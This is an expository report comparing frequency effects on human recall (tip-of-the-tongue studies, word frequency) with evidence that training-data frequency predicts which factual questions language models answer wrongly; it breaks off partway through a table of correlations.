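# Do frequency effects in human learning predict which facts language models get wrong?

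## What is being compared, and what would count as an answer?

Two invented examples show ordinary failures, one by a person and one by a chatbot. In the first, a woman tries to tell a friend who starred in a film she saw last month. She can picture the actor and list two of his other films, but she can't remember his name. When the friend reads out four names, she picks the right one at once. In the second, a user asks a chatbot where a little-known nineteenth-century botanist was born. The chatbot replies in a fluent sentence that names a real town, but the wrong one.

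Frequency might connect the two cases. It means how often a word, name or fact occurs in a person's experience, or in the text from which a language model (the program behind a chatbot) has learned. Psychologists have studied for decades how frequency affects what people can recall, and computer scientists have more recently begun to ask the same about models. Whether the two lines of research can be treated as one affects what to do when a model gets a fact wrong. A better question might bring out the botanist's birthplace if it is in the model roughly as the actor's name is in the woman's memory. But if the model never stored the birthplace, no rewording will help, and the model should say that it doesn't know.

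### How a language model comes to hold a fact

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller values to other words. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers comes to 27 tokens. To write a sentence, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

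The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A model can reliably predict "Virginia Woolf" after "*A Room of One's Own* was written by" only if its parameters somehow link the book to the writer. Each encounter with a fact during training is one exposure. Training doesn't store the fact as a labeled entry, so nobody can look it up in the parameters.

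Prediction also explains why a model answers questions. In ordinary text, answers tend to follow questions. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a good model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* will give a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". Later stages of training strengthen this tendency with many examples of questions and answers. The model handles the question about the obscure botanist in the same way, and some town will be the most likely continuation whether or not the training text ever mentioned the right one. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and the model produces it only if training has made it more likely than a town.

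A language model processes text in stages called layers, and at each layer it represents each piece of text as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer before (*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, 2025). Even the small models trained for *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which have 163 million parameters, represent each token with 768 numbers at each of 12 layers. Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while the model computes new hidden states for every text. A stored fact therefore has to be in the parameters, and a sign that the model is likely to get a particular question wrong would have to show up in the hidden states.

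Many chatbots can now search the web, and when a model looks up the botanist, its answer doesn't show what its parameters hold. Researchers therefore rely on closed-book questions, which are factual questions that the model must answer without documents or search.

### Why most names are rare

Word frequencies are very uneven. The usual approximation is Zipf's law, which says that the *r*th most common word in a long text occurs about 1/*r* times as often as the most common word. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times (close to half as often) and "and" 28,852 times (somewhat more than a third as often).

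Zipf's law fits real texts only roughly. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 English texts, and one version fitted more than 40% of them. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws* reports that frequency falls more steeply among very rare words than the simple formula predicts. This report needs only the general shape of the distribution.

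Suppose a body of text mentions a million people, the most famous a million times, and the counts follow the simple formula exactly. The person at rank 1,000 then gets 1,000 mentions, and the person at rank 100,000 gets ten. Some 900,000 people have ten mentions or fewer, and together they account for about 16% of the mentions, while the top hundred people account for 36%. Those 900,000 people are this example's long tail, a term for the very many entities (people, places, works, events) and facts that text rarely mentions.

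Real counts have a similar shape. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) annotates all of English Wikipedia to trace where each entity appears in a model's training text. About 4.3 million entities have at least one link pointing to them. Roughly three in four of these have ten links or fewer, and only 13,000 have more than a thousand. Even well-known entities differ widely in how often they are mentioned. Chan and colleagues count 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish their data.

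It is hard to count how often a fact appears in a model's training text. "Buffalo" may mean a city or a football team, and the team also appears as "the Bills" or "the team", so a search for one string misses some mentions and picks up false ones. For a fact such as a botanist's birthplace, researchers must also choose whether to count every mention of the botanist or only passages that mention the botanist and the birthplace together. The developers of many leading models do not publish their training text, so researchers have to use a popularity proxy, a stand-in for frequency such as Wikipedia page views.

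Some proxies for frequency in training text are poor. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement, between how often entities occur in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and how often they occur in Dolma, an open collection of training text. There is also no standard cutoff for the long tail, as *TailNLG* (2026) notes, so two studies of "long-tail" facts may cover rather different facts.

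### Storage, retrieval and lying

The woman in the opening case instantly picked the actor's name from four options, which suggests that she had it in memory the whole time but couldn't retrieve it. She would have scored zero on a plain recall test, the same as someone who had never heard of the actor.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. Their example is the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, to which the answer is Oasis. A model that gets this wrong may lack the fact, or it may have stored the fact but be able to use it in only one direction, so that it can say where Oasis first played but fails when the question starts from the club. To tell these cases apart, they show the model the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and check whether it can supply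 what comes next. If it can, they count the fact as encoded, meaning that the model has stored it. Recall is producing the stored fact in answer to a question, so an error on an encoded fact is a recall failure.

The test can mislead in both directions. A model might use a passage of about a hundred words to work out an answer it never stored, so Calderon and colleagues choose facts that are hard to guess and do not let the model reason at length during this step. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because a different cue might have worked. Psychologists have the same problem with people, who may still have a memory that no cue has yet revived.

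None of this makes the wrong birthplace a lie. A liar believes one thing and asserts another in order to mislead. With a model, it is safer to ask about behaviour than about belief. The error would resemble lying if the same model gave the right town under neutral wording but switched to a wrong one when an instruction or a reward favoured the switch. In a recall failure, the model has also stored the truth and outputs something false, but nothing in the situation favours the falsehood. Stating the town flatly when the model's own computation gives it a probability of 0.3 is closer to dishonesty than either missing knowledge or a recall failure. Even if the model has no better answer, the reply overstates how reliable the answer is.

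### Scoring doubt: AUROC and calibration

The claim that a model's confidence tracks its errors requires a measure of how closely the two match. Suppose a model answers ten closed-book questions, gives a confidence level for each answer, and gets six right.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (%) | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
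| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answers with scores of 95 and 90 each outrank all four wrong ones. Those with scores of 80, 75 and 70 outrank three each, and the one with a score of 50 outranks two. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 19 pairs in the correct order, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

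Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. The five most confident answers have an average confidence of 85%, and four (80%) are right. The other five average 50%, and two (40%) are right. The model is a little overconfident on these ten questions, though they are far too few to rule out luck.

A model can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. Compressing the ten confidences into the range from 90% to 99% without changing their order leaves the AUROC at 0.79 but makes the calibration much worse, because every confidence is then at least 90% while only 60% of the answers are right. If the model instead gives every answer a confidence of 60%, its calibration on these ten questions is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 (ties count as half) and the confidences are useless for choosing which answers to withhold. With the original confidences,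 withholding answers below 65% would block three of the four errors and one right answer.

### Three questions that can come apart

Whether human frequency effects predict a model's errors depends on three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next. The first is whether frequency predicts errors in both people and models. The second is whether those errors are of the same kind. The third is whether, if they are, it follows that uncertainty can be read from inside a model.

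For frequency to predict errors, error rates have to fall as exposures rise, in both people and models, and the pattern has to hold when questions are matched for difficulty. Matching matters because rare facts may be hard for other reasons. The botanist's village, for example, may have an odd spelling or share its name with a larger place. The best evidence comes from experiments that give people a controlled number of exposures, or train models on text in which the counts have been changed, and then check whether the errors change. A link that disappeared under matching, or ran in opposite directions in people and models, would count against the claim. A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact being tested. Chan and colleagues find that mentions of a country in the training text correlate with its land area (0.62), so a model that always named the more familiar country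 as the larger one would often be right without knowing any areas. It would be wrong about France and Brazil, because France is mentioned about three times as often but Brazil is some fifteen times larger. Finally, to show that human learning helps predict model errors, the human data should improve on predictions made from exposure counts alone, for instance by showing which of two equally rare facts a model is more likely to miss.

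People and models could show similar error curves for different reasons, because a fact can be missing from memory or stored but hard to retrieve. If a model's failures on rare facts resemble the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person feels sure of knowing a word but cannot produce it, the model should often be able to complete the fact in its original context, pick it out from a list, or produce it when the question is reworded, all without further training. If the model instead fails with every cue and gives a different answer on each attempt, the fact is more likely to be missing. Both kinds of failure probably occur in people and in models, so a comparison should measure the proportion of each and how it changes with frequency. Even a close match in behaviour would not show whether the underlying mechanisms have anything in common.

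The claim that a model's uncertainty can be read from its hidden states needs its own evidence, because neither kind of failure guarantees a readable signal. A model might fail to recall a stored fact and show no trace of this in its hidden states, or it might lack a fact and show an obvious trace simply because the name is unfamiliar. Researchers look for such traces with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from hidden states whether the answer will be right. An AUROC well above 0.5 on topics and question types absent from the probe's training data would support the claim. But a probe that only detects rare names could also score well, since rare names and errors may go together. A stronger test compares questions about equally rare subjects, some of which the model gets right and some wrong. If the AUROC drops to about 0.5 there, the probe has been measuring frequency, and a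 count of mentions would have worked as well.

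## How does exposure affect what people can recall?

Psychologists usually study exposure through single words, because a large collection of text gives a fair estimate of how often an adult has met each one. People produce common words more easily than rare ones. This is called the word frequency effect. *Is Lexical Retrieval in Speech Production like Recall or Recognition?* (MacAndrew, Harley and Colgan, 2000) reports a typical experiment, in which 30 volunteers had five minutes to memorise 60 nouns. Half were words like "ball" and "view", which occur at least 100 times in a million words of English, and half were words like "dove" and "tinsel", which occur fewer than nine times. After a five-minute break, 15 of the volunteers wrote down every word they could remember, and they remembered more of the common ones.

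The other 15 had the easier task of underlining the words they had studied on a list of 120, and the advantage of common words largely disappeared. They were best at recognising rare words that differ by one letter from many other words, such as "cage" (page, rage, sage). One explanation is that rare words stand out on a list, while common words feel familiar whether or not people studied them. So frequency helps most when people have to produce the words themselves.

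List experiments are limited because they test whether adults remember seeing familiar words, such as "dove" and "tinsel", on a list, not whether they can find a word when they need it. Naming pictures comes closer to ordinary speech. Psychologists have known since Oldfield and Wingfield's work in 1965 that people name an object faster when its name is a common word.

The benefit of frequency is roughly logarithmic. Going from 1 to 10 occurrences per million helps about as much as going from 10 to 100, although the second step takes ten times as many extra exposures. One more encounter therefore makes a real difference for a rare word but almost none for a common one. Most names are rare enough that a few more or fewer exposures should matter.

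### Exposures of unequal value

Recall depends on the timing of exposures as well as their number. In a 2008 study by Cepeda and colleagues, more than 1,350 people learned a set of obscure facts, reviewed them after a gap of up to three and a half months, and took a final test up to a year later. Everyone had two study sessions, but how much they remembered depended on the gap between them. For a test one week after the review, the best gap was about 20% to 40% of that week. For a test a year later, it was about 5% to 10% of the year, or roughly three to five weeks. People remembered less when the gap was much shorter or longer than the best one.

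The number of different contexts in which people see a word also matters. Adelman, Brown and Quesada (2006) compared how often a word occurs in a body of text with how many different passages contain it. The number of passages predicted how quickly people read words aloud or recognised them as real words. After the researchers accounted for this number, repetition did not make people any faster. A name that one long article repeats fifty times may therefore be harder to recall than a name that appears once in each of fifty articles, though reading speed is only indirect evidence about recall.

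Age of acquisition, the age at which a person first learned a word, is harder to separate from frequency. People find words they learned early easier to produce, but they have also had more years to use them. Some psychologists think early words have a further advantage because they gain more connections as people link later knowledge to them. The best data on this question come from a study of tip-of-the-tongue states, which also distinguishes words people don't know from words they know but can't recall.

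### Producing tip-of-the-tongue states on demand

Until the 1960s, psychologists had to wait for tip-of-the-tongue states to happen. Roger Brown and David McNeill, both at Harvard, found a way to induce them in an experiment published in 1966. They read 56 students the dictionary definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" (a flat-bottomed boat), "apse" (a domed recess in a church) and "caduceus" (the staff that Hermes carries). Students raised their hands if the word was on the tip of their tongue and they felt it was about to come back, while the others waited. Those who raised their hands wrote down what they could about the word: its first letter, its number of syllables, and any words of similar sound or meaning. The experimenters then read out the answer, and the students judged whether it was the word they had been looking for.

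In *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, Alan Brown (1991) reports that 13% of retrieval attempts in the experiment produced a tip-of-the-tongue state. Of the 56 students, 47 had at least one, and 48 of the 49 definitions caused at least one. Later experiments with similar definitions gave rates between 11% and 18%, and one that put trivia questions to older adults gave a rate of 26%. Young people who keep diaries of these states record one or two a week, and older people record two to four. Diaries probably miss some, since people forget the ones that pass quickly.

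The tip-of-the-tongue feeling was sometimes about a different word from the one the experimenters had in mind. According to the chapter *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, students reported 360 of these states, and in 233 they either accepted the experimenters' word or found one of their own. In those 233 cases, they named the right first letter 57% of the time. They also offered 224 words that sounded like the answer, such as "sandbag" for "sampan", but only 95 that were similar in meaning.

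Brown and McNeill took this as evidence that the students had recalled part of the word. But they had not asked students who were not in the state for first letters, so they had nothing to compare the 57% with, and some first letters are easy to guess. Later studies found evidence that people in the state may simply guess more. The experiment does show that people can fail to produce a word and then recognise it as the one they wanted, like the woman who could not name the actor.

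### Why a known word fails to come

The leading explanation is the transmission deficit account, which Deborah Burke, Donald MacKay and colleagues set out in 1991. It is based on a distinction between selecting a word and finding its sound. *Priming the Tip of the Tongue* (Rastle and Burke, 1996) describes the process in detail, and one of its questions is a useful example: what do we call the nylon fastener made of two pieces that stick to each other?

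The question first activates what the person knows about fasteners and synthetic fabrics. This activation spreads to the words that fit, and the person selects the one that receives the most, "Velcro". The person now knows more about it than the question supplied and may feel sure of knowing the word. But to produce its sound, activation must also spread from the word to its syllables, and from the syllables to the individual sounds. If these links are weak, too little activation reaches the sounds, and the person is left with the meaning, the feeling of knowing the word and perhaps an opening "v".

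The links weaken when a person uses the word rarely, hasn't used it for a long time, or grows older. Only the first two causes are matters of exposure. On this account, an older person's links pass on less activation than a young person's even when both use the word equally often and have used it equally recently.

The account also explains why people lose access to a word's sound before its meaning. James and Burke (2000), in *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, point out that many links connect a word's meaning to the word, so one weak link does little damage. But the path to each sound usually depends on a single link. So older people do well on vocabulary tests, where they need only the meaning, but struggle to come up with names. If activation fails before the person has selected a word, they answer "don't know", even though the word may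 be in memory.

If weak links cause the trouble, saying the word should strengthen them and make a later failure less likely. Rastle and Burke tested this with 30 students and 30 adults aged 64 to 82. The participants first read each of 45 words aloud once, supposedly to rate how hard it was to pronounce. A few minutes later, after a vocabulary test, they answered 90 general knowledge questions, half of which had those words as answers. Having recently said the answer reduced tip-of-the-tongue states from 7.4% to 3.7% of questions among the students, and from 15.6% to 9.5% among the older adults.

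In the second experiment, participants had seen the answers to all the questions beforehand. The older adults' rate of tip-of-the-tongue states again fell, from 19.8% to 9.7%, but the students' rate hardly changed (10.6% and 9.1%). Rastle and Burke suspect that some students noticed the connection between the earlier words and the questions, and reported a tip-of-the-tongue state when they would otherwise have said "don't know", reasoning that they must know a word they had just seen. Some students did mention the connection, and the explanation is plausible, but it came after the results were known.

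Participants in the same experiment had judged some of the words for pleasantness, which requires thinking about meaning, and had counted the syllables or capital letters in others. Judging pleasantness increased correct answers the most, but it prevented no more of the older adults' tip-of-the-tongue states than the other two tasks did. All three tasks involve reading the word, which brings its sound to mind even when people read silently. If these states don't come from trouble with a word's meaning, one would expect extra thought about meaning to make no difference to them.

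Evidence for an effect of frequency is more mixed. Harley and Bown found in 1998 that tip-of-the-tongue states are more likely for uncommon words. In *Assessing the Utility of Predicted Brain Age for Explaining Variability*, Prystauka, Rahman and colleagues (2025) gave 200 definitions to 80 adults aged 60 to 81. Participants reported a tip-of-the-tongue state and then confirmed the word in 17% of cases. These states were somewhat less common for frequent words, but the evidence was weak because the data were only 2.3 times as likely if frequency had an effect as if it had none. Researchers usually want a factor of at least three. Age made no difference, perhaps because 86% of participants were between 60 and 70.

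### Do similar words get in the way?

Most people have had a wrong name stick in their mind while they tried to recall the right one. The rival explanation, the blocking account, is that a similar-sounding word comes to mind first and obstructs the right one. If so, being given a similar-sounding word should make recall harder. It should help if the problem is instead weak links to the right word's sounds, because the two words share some of those sounds.

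In 1989, Gregory Jones reported evidence for blocking. He read out definitions, each with a cue word. One definition was "medieval forerunner of chemistry" (alchemy), and its cue was "axial", which starts with the same sound. People reported more tip-of-the-tongue states when the cue sounded like the answer than when it didn't.

Meyer and Bock (1992), in *The tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, found two weaknesses in this result. Jones had not reported correct answers, so the extra tip-of-the-tongue states might have come from people who would otherwise have had no idea of the word, for whom such a state is progress. He had also used different definitions with each kind of cue, and some definitions may have been harder.

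Meyer and Bock therefore paired every definition with every kind of cue, across different groups of students. With 411 students and 36 definitions, cues that sounded like the answer led to 1,013 correct answers, cues related in meaning to 951, and unrelated cues to 917. The differences were small, but they were the opposite of what blocking would produce. In a second experiment, 348 students tried to answer first and saw the cue only if they failed. Cues that sounded like the answer then led to 108 more correct answers, cues related in meaning to 49, and unrelated cues to 28. Even the similar-sounding cues led to a correct answer after fewer than one in twenty failed attempts.

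They then went back to Jones's own pairing of definitions and kinds of cue and got his pattern again, with 375 correct answers for similar-sounding cues and 577 for unrelated ones. This happened because Jones had paired the similar-sounding cues with harder definitions. In the second experiment, before seeing any cue, students had answered the definitions from his unrelated group about 1.7 times as often as those from his similar-sound group.

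Meyer and Bock told students in the second experiment that the cue might help, so a student could have used it as a hint and run through words beginning with the same sound. James and Burke designed their experiments to rule this out. Before a question, participants read ten words aloud and rated how hard each was to pronounce. On half the trials, five of the ten words shared a sound or two with the answer. For the answer "abdicate", for example, the list included "indigent", "truncate" and "tradition", mixed with words like "velvet" and "publish". Participants could not easily have worked out the answer from such a list, but they still gave more correct answers and had fewer tip-of-the-tongue states after lists with shared sounds.

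In the second experiment, participants read the list only after failing to answer. The shared sounds helped people in a tip-of-the-tongue state, who felt sure they knew the word, but did not help people who had said "don't know". This suggests that cues can distinguish a word that someone can almost recall from one that is missing from memory or much harder to recall.

James and Burke also list several studies, the earliest from 1966, in which people recovered more missing words after seeing the initial letters, and one in which initials helped participants recall people's names. Harley and Bown's results count against blocking too. With length and frequency held constant, people had more tip-of-the-tongue states for words with few similar-sounding neighbours, such as "corpse". If similar words blocked recall, words with many neighbours should have caused more.

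In the diaries that Burke and colleagues collected in 1991, tip-of-the-tongue states lasted considerably longer when a wrong word kept coming back. They argued that the wrong word comes to mind because the person has failed to recall the right one. On their account, having just come to mind makes the wrong word easier to recall than the right one for a while, so it can prolong the failure even though it didn't cause it.

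Oliver and Humphreys (2019), in *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat*, add that the failure can become a habit. They gave 40 students the same definitions twice, a week apart, and asked them to think aloud when stuck. When a student had a tip-of-the-tongue state for the same word both times, the same wrong word or fragment came back in 26% of cases, against 13% when the student had said "don't know" both times. Of the material that came back, 59% sounded like the target word in the first case and 12% in the second. Their explanation, which lies between the two accounts, is that links to the right sounds are too weak, but the person also settles into a particular wrong pattern that grows stronger each time it recurs. Earlier experiments from the same group fit this idea, since people were more likely to get stuck again if they had spent longer searching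 without success, and less likely if they had found the word for themselves. Trying to recall a word is therefore also a kind of exposure, and a failed attempt may reinforce the wrong answer.

### Famous faces and places

Barry, Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, studied the names of people and places, which are very different from definitions of rare words. They showed 80 adults aged 18 to 35 in the Basque Country 220 pictures of famous faces and 220 of famous places. For each picture, participants reported whether they knew the name, had it on the tip of the tongue, found the picture familiar but could not recall the name, or did not know it.

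After either of the first two responses, participants picked the name from four options. For the Eiffel Tower, the wrong options were the Perret, Pleyel and Egée Towers. They then answered three questions, each with five possible answers: how old they were when they first encountered the name, how many times in their lives they had retrieved it (from "1–50" to "more than 200"), and when they had last encountered it (from a week ago to more than two years ago).

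The main analysis compares "known" responses with tip-of-the-tongue responses and leaves out the other two. It therefore concerns names that people believed they had in memory, and asks what separates the ones they could produce from the ones they couldn't. The results are odds ratios, one for each step along the five answers, with the other two factors held constant:

| One step towards | Faces | Places |
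|---|---|---|
| More frequent retrieval | 0.681 | 0.672 |
| Longer since the last encounter | 1.508 | 1.456 |
| Later acquisition | 1.126 | 1.274 |

An odds ratio below 1 means fewer tip-of-the-tongue states, and one above 1 means more. Suppose one in five responses to a group of faces is a tip-of-the-tongue state and the rest are "known", so the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. One step up in frequency multiplies the odds by 0.681, which lowers the share of tip-of-the-tongue states from 20% to about 15%. A last encounter one step further back in time raises the share from the same 20% to about 27%, while later acquisition raises it only to about 22%.

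Barry and colleagues nevertheless write that age of acquisition predicts these states better than frequency does. Their own ratios contradict this. A ratio below 1 must be inverted before it can be compared with one above 1, so 0.681 becomes 1.47 and 0.672 becomes 1.49. Frequency and recency thus have effects of about the same size, and age of acquisition has the smallest effect for both faces and places.

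In an analysis of frequency alone, the odds of a tip-of-the-tongue state were about 7.6 times as high for faces whose names people had retrieved up to 50 times as for those whose names they had retrieved more than 200 times. For places, the odds were almost 16 times as high. These figures overstate the effect of frequency itself, because people also tend to have learned often-used names early and encountered them recently.

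The separate analyses of age of acquisition and recency need some caution. For faces, the five published ratios for age of acquisition match the five for recency to within 0.001, which looks more like an error in preparing the table than a coincidence. The ratios for places show no such match. For places, the odds were about 10 times as high for names learned after age 21 as for names learned before age six, and about 15 times as high for names last encountered over two years ago as for names last encountered in the past week.

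The ratios are also less precise than they appear. There were far fewer tip-of-the-tongue responses than "known" ones, so Barry and colleagues duplicated tip-of-the-tongue responses at random until the two groups were equal in size. The copies add no information, but they make the margins of error narrower than they should be.

The more serious problem is that participants rated frequency themselves. People don't count how often they have retrieved a name like "Eiffel Tower", so someone who has just failed to produce it may conclude that they seldom use it. The failure would then affect the rating, a possibility Barry and colleagues acknowledge. Rastle and Burke's experiment avoids this problem because they decided beforehand which words people would say, but it tested one recent exposure rather than a lifetime of them. The two kinds of evidence support each other, but neither reliably shows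 how recall failures vary with the true number of exposures.

### The puzzle of familiar names

Diary studies seem to conflict with the idea that frequent use makes a name easier to recall. When people write down their tip-of-the-tongue states as they happen, the missing word is often the name of someone they know well. Rastle and Burke report that proper names made up about 68% of the cases in the 1991 diaries, and Barry and colleagues cite earlier diary studies in which the names of friends and family were common.

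People may record more failures to recall close friends' names than acquaintances' names because they use their friends' names far more often. For example, if a man uses his close friends' names 2,000 times a year and fails 0.5% of the time, he will record ten failures in his diary. If he needs the names of distant acquaintances only 20 times a year and fails 20% of the time, he will record four, even though each attempt at an acquaintance's name is 40 times as likely to fail. Diaries leave out successful attempts, so they cannot give a failure rate. Experiments can measure this rate because everyone gets the same number of attempts at each kind of word.

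People may also know a name well without having encountered it recently. The acquaintances in the 1991 diaries were people whom the diarists knew very well but had not been in touch with lately. The average time since the last contact was about three months for 18- to 21-year-olds and four years for 65- to 75-year-olds. The diarists had encountered these names many times but seldom recently, and the transmission deficit account predicts trouble recalling such names. Barry and colleagues add that friends and celebrities may also differ, since people remember friends through shared events and most celebrities only through the media.

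Even so, exposure doesn't fully explain why names are hard to recall. In Rastle and Burke's first experiment, proper names caused more tip-of-the-tongue states than common nouns. Among the older adults, these states accounted for 29% of failures to produce a proper name and 19% of failures to produce a common noun. Saying both kinds of word a few minutes earlier did not narrow the gap, as it should have if names were harder only because people use them less often or less recently.

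Rastle and Burke think it more promising to look at how memory represents names. The common noun "baker" is linked to bread, ovens and everyone who does the job, whereas the surname Baker gives no information about the person who has it. A birthplace is similarly arbitrary, since few other facts about a botanist would help anyone work out where they were born. Such facts may therefore be hard to recall for a reason that exposure counts don't measure.

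## Does frequency in the training data predict which facts a model gets wrong?

No one can list every time a person has encountered a name, so psychologists rely on word counts and people's own estimates. A language model is exposed to a name only through its training text, so researchers who have that text can count the exposures. They can also remove or add exposures and retrain the model.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues made one of the first large counts of training documents relevant to a question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, since these often state how the two are connected. They used an entity linker, a program that matches names in text to database entries. It took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

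They then compared the counts with the accuracy of several families of models on trivia questions. The largest version of BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, got 25% right when about ten documents mentioned the subject and the answer together, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents, a logarithmic pattern like the one in people.

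Counting the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer gives only a rough measure of how many state the fact. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 such documents, 33% contained the answer, another 27% contained something relevant, and the rest contained nothing useful. Counting both names still mattered. Counts of documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer, also tracked accuracy across all questions, but they had no relation to accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together fewer than five times. This suggests that even many documents about Dante do little to help a model name his birthplace if none of them mentions Florence.

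Questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. When Kandpal and colleagues looked at people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, these people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. So did models given the paragraph containing the answer. A rare name might still be harder to memorise.

Kandpal and colleagues ran a better test by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. They first trained it on C4, a large collection of web text. They then picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of one of these questions, and trained a second model on what remained. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had originally had many such documents, but barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

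This is good evidence that exposure causes knowledge, but the deletions removed about 30% of C4, including much else about the same people and places, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from losing that background information. The experiment also doesn't show how accuracy depends on the number of documents that remain, because Kandpal and colleagues deleted all the documents for a question rather than half or a tenth of them.

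### Page views instead of counts

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) estimated popularity from monthly Wikipedia page views, which let them include GPT-3, whose training text OpenAI has not published. They tested ten models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions they wrote on 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and GPT-Neo, an open model with 20 billion parameters, answered 25% correctly.

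The correlation between a correct answer and the logarithm of the subject's page views ranged from about 0.1 in a small model to about 0.4 in the strongest version of GPT-3. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, the one with 20 billion answered 16%, and GPT-3 answered 19%.

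The effect of page views on accuracy depended heavily on the kind of fact. Accuracy climbed steadily with page views when the question was about a film's director. For questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high regardless of page views, because models can often guess a country from a name. Models could also guess at colours, and often answered "red".

Mallen and colleagues also used page views, a crude measure of popularity, to decide when to give a model retrieved text. Retrieved passages helped with obscure subjects but sometimes led large models to wrong answers about popular ones, so their system searches Wikipedia only when a subject's page views fall below a threshold. It raised accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

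Gottesman and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on their annotated Wikipedia and compared several ways of predicting which PopQA questions a model would get right. The best predictor was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer, ahead of page views and separate counts of the subject and the answer. The same was true for models that other groups had trained on much broader text. Page views give every fact about an actor the same score, including the actor's most famous role and a birthplace that the page may mention only once.

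These small models did much worse on rare facts than on common ones. The best one correctly answered 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but only 7.4% of PopQA as a whole, which consists mostly of rare facts. OLMo-2, which is similar in size but was trained on far more text, scored 74% and 13.9%.

### The same fact under another name

The questions in all these studies use one name for each subject, usually the title of its Wikipedia article. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked about the same facts using different names for the subject. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT", for example, to the article "The New York Times".

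A preliminary test gave Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, 14,489 pairs of questions that differed only in the name used for the subject. In 23.7% of the pairs, the model got one question right and the other wrong. It gave David Guetta's occupation correctly as DJ, but when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back, it answered "actor". The article title usually worked better, but in 608 pairs only the alternative name produced the right answer. Some of these reversals are probably lucky, since "actor" is a correct guess for many people.

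The main study covered 14,672 facts and 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Changing the spelling or punctuation of a name seldom changed a model's answer. For example, models gave J. M. Coetzee's birthplace as Cape Town with or without the full stops. Using pseudonyms, former names or initials changed answers far more often, and even the strongest models were not fully consistent.

For the ten models with public training text, Nishida and colleagues counted how often the text mentions each entity under any name, and how often it uses the particular name in the question. Both counts correlated with accuracy in every model. To separate the two, they calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly one count correlates with accuracy after removing what the other count explains.

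When the question used the article title, the total count for the entity still correlated with accuracy at 0.10 to 0.20, while the count for the title itself had almost no remaining correlation. When the question used an alternative name, both counts usually helped predict accuracy. So passages that use the name Pelé seem to help a model answer questions about Edson Arantes do Nascimento, but less than they would if the model treated the two names as interchangeable. A wrong answer to a question that uses one name is therefore weak evidence that the model never stored the fact.

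These results are correlations, but Chan and colleagues changed the frequencies themselves in their experiments on comparing countries. Early in training, small models trained on natural text, where a few countries dominate, picked whichever country had appeared more often. When the researchers sampled the text so that all countries came up about equally often, this bias was much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. Under the natural distribution, some of the bias lasted until late in training, and accuracy stayed higher when the right answer was the more frequent country.

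### How good is the prediction?

Frequency predicts the average accuracy of a large group of questions well and the outcome of a single question poorly. These are some of the correlations that Nishida and colleagues found across all names:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy and entity count | Accuracy and name count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
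| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.21 | 0.17 |
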